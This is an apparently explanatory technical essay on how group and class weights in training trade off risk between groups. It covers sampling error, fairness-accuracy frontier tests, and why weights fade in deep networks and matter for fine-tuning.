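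The error in p is the four-point sampling error times group 2's weight, so it is nine times as large in the last row as in the first. In the last row, the sampling error comes from group 2, but group 1's risk changes far more because the prediction is close to group 2's best, where group 2's risk is nearly flat.

With equal weights, the developer gets the prediction that weights of 0.533 and 0.467 would select if the true rates were known. All three selected predictions are still on the true front. When there is only one number to estimate, an error usually moves the classifier along the front, but errors in a model with many parameters can also raise both groups' risks.

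The weighted sum of the true risks barely changes. In the middle row it rises by 0.0004, about a thirtieth of the change in either group's risk. Fallah and colleagues prove more generally, for linear models, that the rise in the weighted sum is quadratic in the estimation error, while the change in each group's risk also includes a term proportional to the error. The weights make these proportional terms cancel, so a developer who monitors only the weighted loss can miss a sizeable transfer of risk from one group to the other.

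Averaged over many samples, the weighted risk in the running example rises by

μ_1² × 0.16/n_1 + μ_2² × 0.16/n_2.

With 900 cases in group 1 and 100 in group 2, this is 0.00016 for a weight of 0.1 on group 2, 0.00044 for equal weights and 0.0013 for a weight of 0.9. Because the weight is squared, raising the smallest group's weight about thirtyfold, as rebalancing did in the intensive-care sample, multiplies that group's term by nearly 1,000. The formula is at best a rough guide for a neural network. Pooled training may still be the wrong choice, because the target it estimates precisely may be a trade-off that nobody wants.

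### What a sample can deliver for linear models

Fallah and colleagues study two groups whose outcomes depend linearly on the features, with different coefficients in each group. They fit one linear model to both groups under squared error. For given weights, they look for the estimator whose expected excess weighted risk is smallest in the worst case.

The best way to estimate the classifier depends on what the developer knows about the features. A lender may know the characteristics of all its applicants but the repayment records of only a few. It should fit the two groups separately by least squares and combine the coefficients using the known covariance matrices. No other estimator has a better worst case. A lender without that knowledge should minimise the weighted training loss, which comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. With a single group, knowing the distribution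 of the features would make no difference.

The weighted training loss has two sources of error. One is the noise in the outcomes, which contributes roughly the formula above multiplied by the number of features d. The other arises because the right compromise depends on how widely the features vary in each group, which the sample only estimates. Suppose there is one feature and the developer knows that its best coefficient is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2. If the feature's mean square is 1 in both groups, equal weights give a coefficient of 0.5. But if the sample has mean squares of 0.9 and 1.1, the weighted training loss is lowest at 1.1/(0.9 + 1.1) = 0.55. If group 2's best coefficient were 3, the error would be 0.15 instead of 0.05. Fallah and colleagues call the contribution from this second source the bias term, and it grows with the square of the distance between the groups' coefficients.

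The best way to divide a sample between the groups depends on which error a developer wants to reduce. The first error is smallest when more of the cases come from a group with a higher weight, noisier outcomes or more widely spread features. In the running example with equal weights, 500 cases from each group would cut the expected rise from 0.00044 to 0.00016. The second error is smallest when the groups' samples are the same size, whatever the weights. In the simulations, the best share of cases from one group shifted from near that group's weight towards one half as the difference between the groups' coefficients grew.

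Estimation can raise one group's risk more than another's even when their samples are the same size. In a simulation with 30 cases from each group and 15 features, risk rose more for the group whose features were 2.5 times as spread out. With equal spread and samples of 50 and 30, the two groups' risks rose by about the same amount. Fallah and colleagues also compute an effective weight, the weight whose true solution lies closest to the fitted model's risk vector. This weight was nearer the middle than the chosen one, so a planner who strongly favoured one group got a classifier that favoured it less than intended.

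For a fixed choice of weights, the expected rise in the weighted risk shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The whole front converges more slowly. With high probability, and ignoring smaller terms, the distance between the achieved and intended risk vectors is at most a constant times √(d/n_1) + √(d/n_2) for all weights at once. The bound therefore still holds if a hospital board looks at the whole front before choosing its weights. The smaller group contributes the larger term. With samples of 900 and 100, collecting 8,100 more cases from group 1 lowers the bound by about 17%, while collecting 300 more from group 2 lowers it by about 37%.

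The results for squared error are sharp. For logistic regression, Fallah and colleagues derive only the leading terms, which show the same two errors and the same transfer of risk between groups.

### Testing whether a classifier is on the front

An auditor, by contrast, starts with an existing classifier and asks whether a better one was possible. Liu and Molinari study yes-or-no decisions with two groups and no restriction on the class of classifiers. Liang and colleagues showed that the attainable risk set is convex in this setting, so its supporting lines describe it completely.

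Liu and Molinari find these lines by first estimating the expected loss of each decision for each group, given the features. For any pair of weights, they then choose the better decision for each case and average the results. They prove that the errors in all the lines jointly shrink like 1/√n and are approximately normal in large samples, which gives the thresholds for tests. Their 2025 revision uses a debiased estimator, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the estimated losses.

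One test is for deciding whether the algorithm should be allowed to use group identity. According to Liang and colleagues, withholding it worsens every point of the fairness-accuracy frontier if and only if each group has the lower risk at its own best point. The test takes the gap in risk, group 1's minus group 2's, at each group's best point and multiplies the two gaps. A clearly negative product favours using group identity, though the law may forbid it. In the medical example, the gaps are 0.22 − 0.58 and 0.30 − 0.34, so the product is positive. But with 100 patients per group, the second gap has a standard error of about 0.066. Even if both classifiers were known exactly, the estimated product would have the wrong sign in more than a quarter of samples.

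Another test concerns what US discrimination law calls a less discriminatory alternative. When a selection process disadvantages a protected group, the employer can defend it as a business necessity, and the challenger can reply that another process would meet the same need with less disparity. Liu and Molinari consider all the risk vectors that improve on the existing algorithm by the standard of the fairness-accuracy frontier. If the algorithm is on the frontier, a straight line separates these vectors from the attainable set. The test looks for such a line and rejects the algorithm if no line comes close to separating the two sets.

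A rejection is good evidence that a better classifier exists, but the developer still has to train it on limited data. A failure to reject is much weaker evidence for the algorithm, especially when one group has few cases, and in court that weakness would favour the defendant. Liu and Molinari also estimate the distance from an algorithm to the fairest point on the frontier. In their revised paper, they apply the methods to algorithms for hospital care management and find alternatives that are both fairer and more accurate.

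### Models that fit every training case

Fallah and colleagues assume more cases than parameters in each group, but large neural networks often have far more parameters than cases. When such networks can fit every training case, the training front is a single point, so all positive weights have the same minimisers, the classifiers that reach that point.

In linear networks with one head per task, a wide enough shared layer has the same effect, although the training losses may not reach zero because a linear fit can be poor. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* also proves that a ReLU network with n × k hidden units can reach zero loss on all k tasks with n training cases. The proof uses a block of n units to fit each task's labels exactly and connects each head only to its own block. If groups share one output, a single block with one unit per case across all groups is enough,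 provided that no two cases have the same features but different outcomes.

The theorem on weights still holds when networks reach zero training risk on both groups, but the weights no longer help the developer choose between those networks. Two networks can both have training risks of (0, 0) while their risks on new patients are (0.05, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.12). Both minimise the weighted sum of training risks for every choice of positive weights, so which one the developer gets depends on the starting point and the training procedure. Under cross-entropy, the training risks approach zero without reaching it, so no minimiser exists, as with logistic regression on separable data.

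Searches such as APStar and BADR adjust the weights based on measured results, so they can't use training risks that are all zero. They need cases held out from training, which brings back the sampling problem. An error rate of 30% measured on 100 cases has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and the group that most needs attention usually has the fewest cases to hold out.

### Why the weights fade during training

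A model with two parameters shows what happens during training. Suppose group 1's only training case depends on θ_1 and group 2's on θ_2. Each parameter should equal 1, and the loss is squared error. If both parameters start at zero and training takes very small steps, the gap 1 − θ_a after time t is e^(−2μ_a t). The last column shows the final solution when the developer adds a penalty of 0.1 × (θ_1² + θ_2²), which is θ_a = μ_a/(μ_a + 0.1).

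| weights | (θ_1, θ_2) at time 5 | at time 50 | with the penalty, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.993, 0.993) | (1.000, 1.000) | (0.833, 0.833) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1.000, 0.632) | (1.000, 1.000) | (0.900, 0.500) |

The weights set how fast each group's case is learned but don't affect where training ends. Stopping early preserves their effect, and so does the penalty, because fitting the two groups' cases must then be traded off against keeping the penalty small. But a penalty of 0.001 instead of 0.1 would give (0.999, 0.990) in the second row, so how much the weights matter depends largely on the strength of the penalty.

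Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share showed no clear relation to the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

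Under cross-entropy, this happens because a weight acts like a shift in the score. For a correctly classified case with a large score z, the loss is about e^(−z), so multiplying it by 256 is the same as lowering z by log 256, or about 5.5. That shift matters while scores are small and becomes negligible as they grow. An L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the parameters, keeps the scores from growing without limit, and in the experiments it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the scores and restored none of the effect. Byrd and Lipton objected that a developer should not have to tune a penalty for weights to take effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect.

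Leaving out some cases of one class changed the final network, but giving them less weight did not. The effect of the class weights also faded slowly. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the data, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Many networks in practical use are therefore trained too briefly for the effect of the class weights to disappear.

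Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency make these times roughly equal but don't change the end state.

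### Weighting groups in large models

Developers often adapt a large network by retraining only its last layer, which leaves a linear model with perhaps a few cases per parameter. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work there but that the usual choice is too small. Let π be the rare class's share of the cases, R the ratio of common to rare cases, and δ the number of parameters divided by the number of cases. For two bell-shaped classes under squared error, the weight per rare case that equalises the two error rates on new data is

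R + (R − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight is 7, while the standard recipe uses R = 4. The rare class's group weight is then 0.64 instead of 0.5. If each class's mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the formulas give an error rate of 5.5% for both classes. Discarding common cases until the classes are equally large gives 9.1%, and unlimited data would give 2.3%. Once δ reaches 2π, the rare class does worse at any weight. In tests on photographs of faces and objects, fewer cases also tended to require a larger weight.

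The apparent conflict with the warning that a large weight magnifies sampling error comes from a difference in aims. Fallah and colleagues treat the weights as the planner's preferences and measure how far the fitted model falls short of them. Stromberg and colleagues want equal error rates on new cases, so they adjust the weight until they get them.

Results for fine-tuned language models are similar. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, giving more weight to categories of label that the model kept getting wrong. According to the paper, a large network can use the extra weight to memorise those categories' training cases. A stronger L2 penalty lowered the loss on held-out cases in every category, and the range across categories narrowed from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) weights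 kinds of text instead of people. It separates the informative part of the training text, which can be as little as 0.89% of it, from boilerplate. On one benchmark, balancing the two gave a score of about 0.95, compared with about 0.91 for a method that performed like ordinary fine-tuning.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that weighting aligns the training loss with the population's error when the sample is unbalanced. It also notes that training long enough without weights can sometimes make up for the imbalance by driving the loss on every case close to zero.

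That remedy is unavailable when a model cannot fit its data, which probably explains why weights still matter when developers train language models from scratch on huge collections of text. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports that the weights on different domains of text at that stage shape what the model knows. Developers can choose them with low-compute experiments on small models, because the mixtures rank in much the same order for small and large models.
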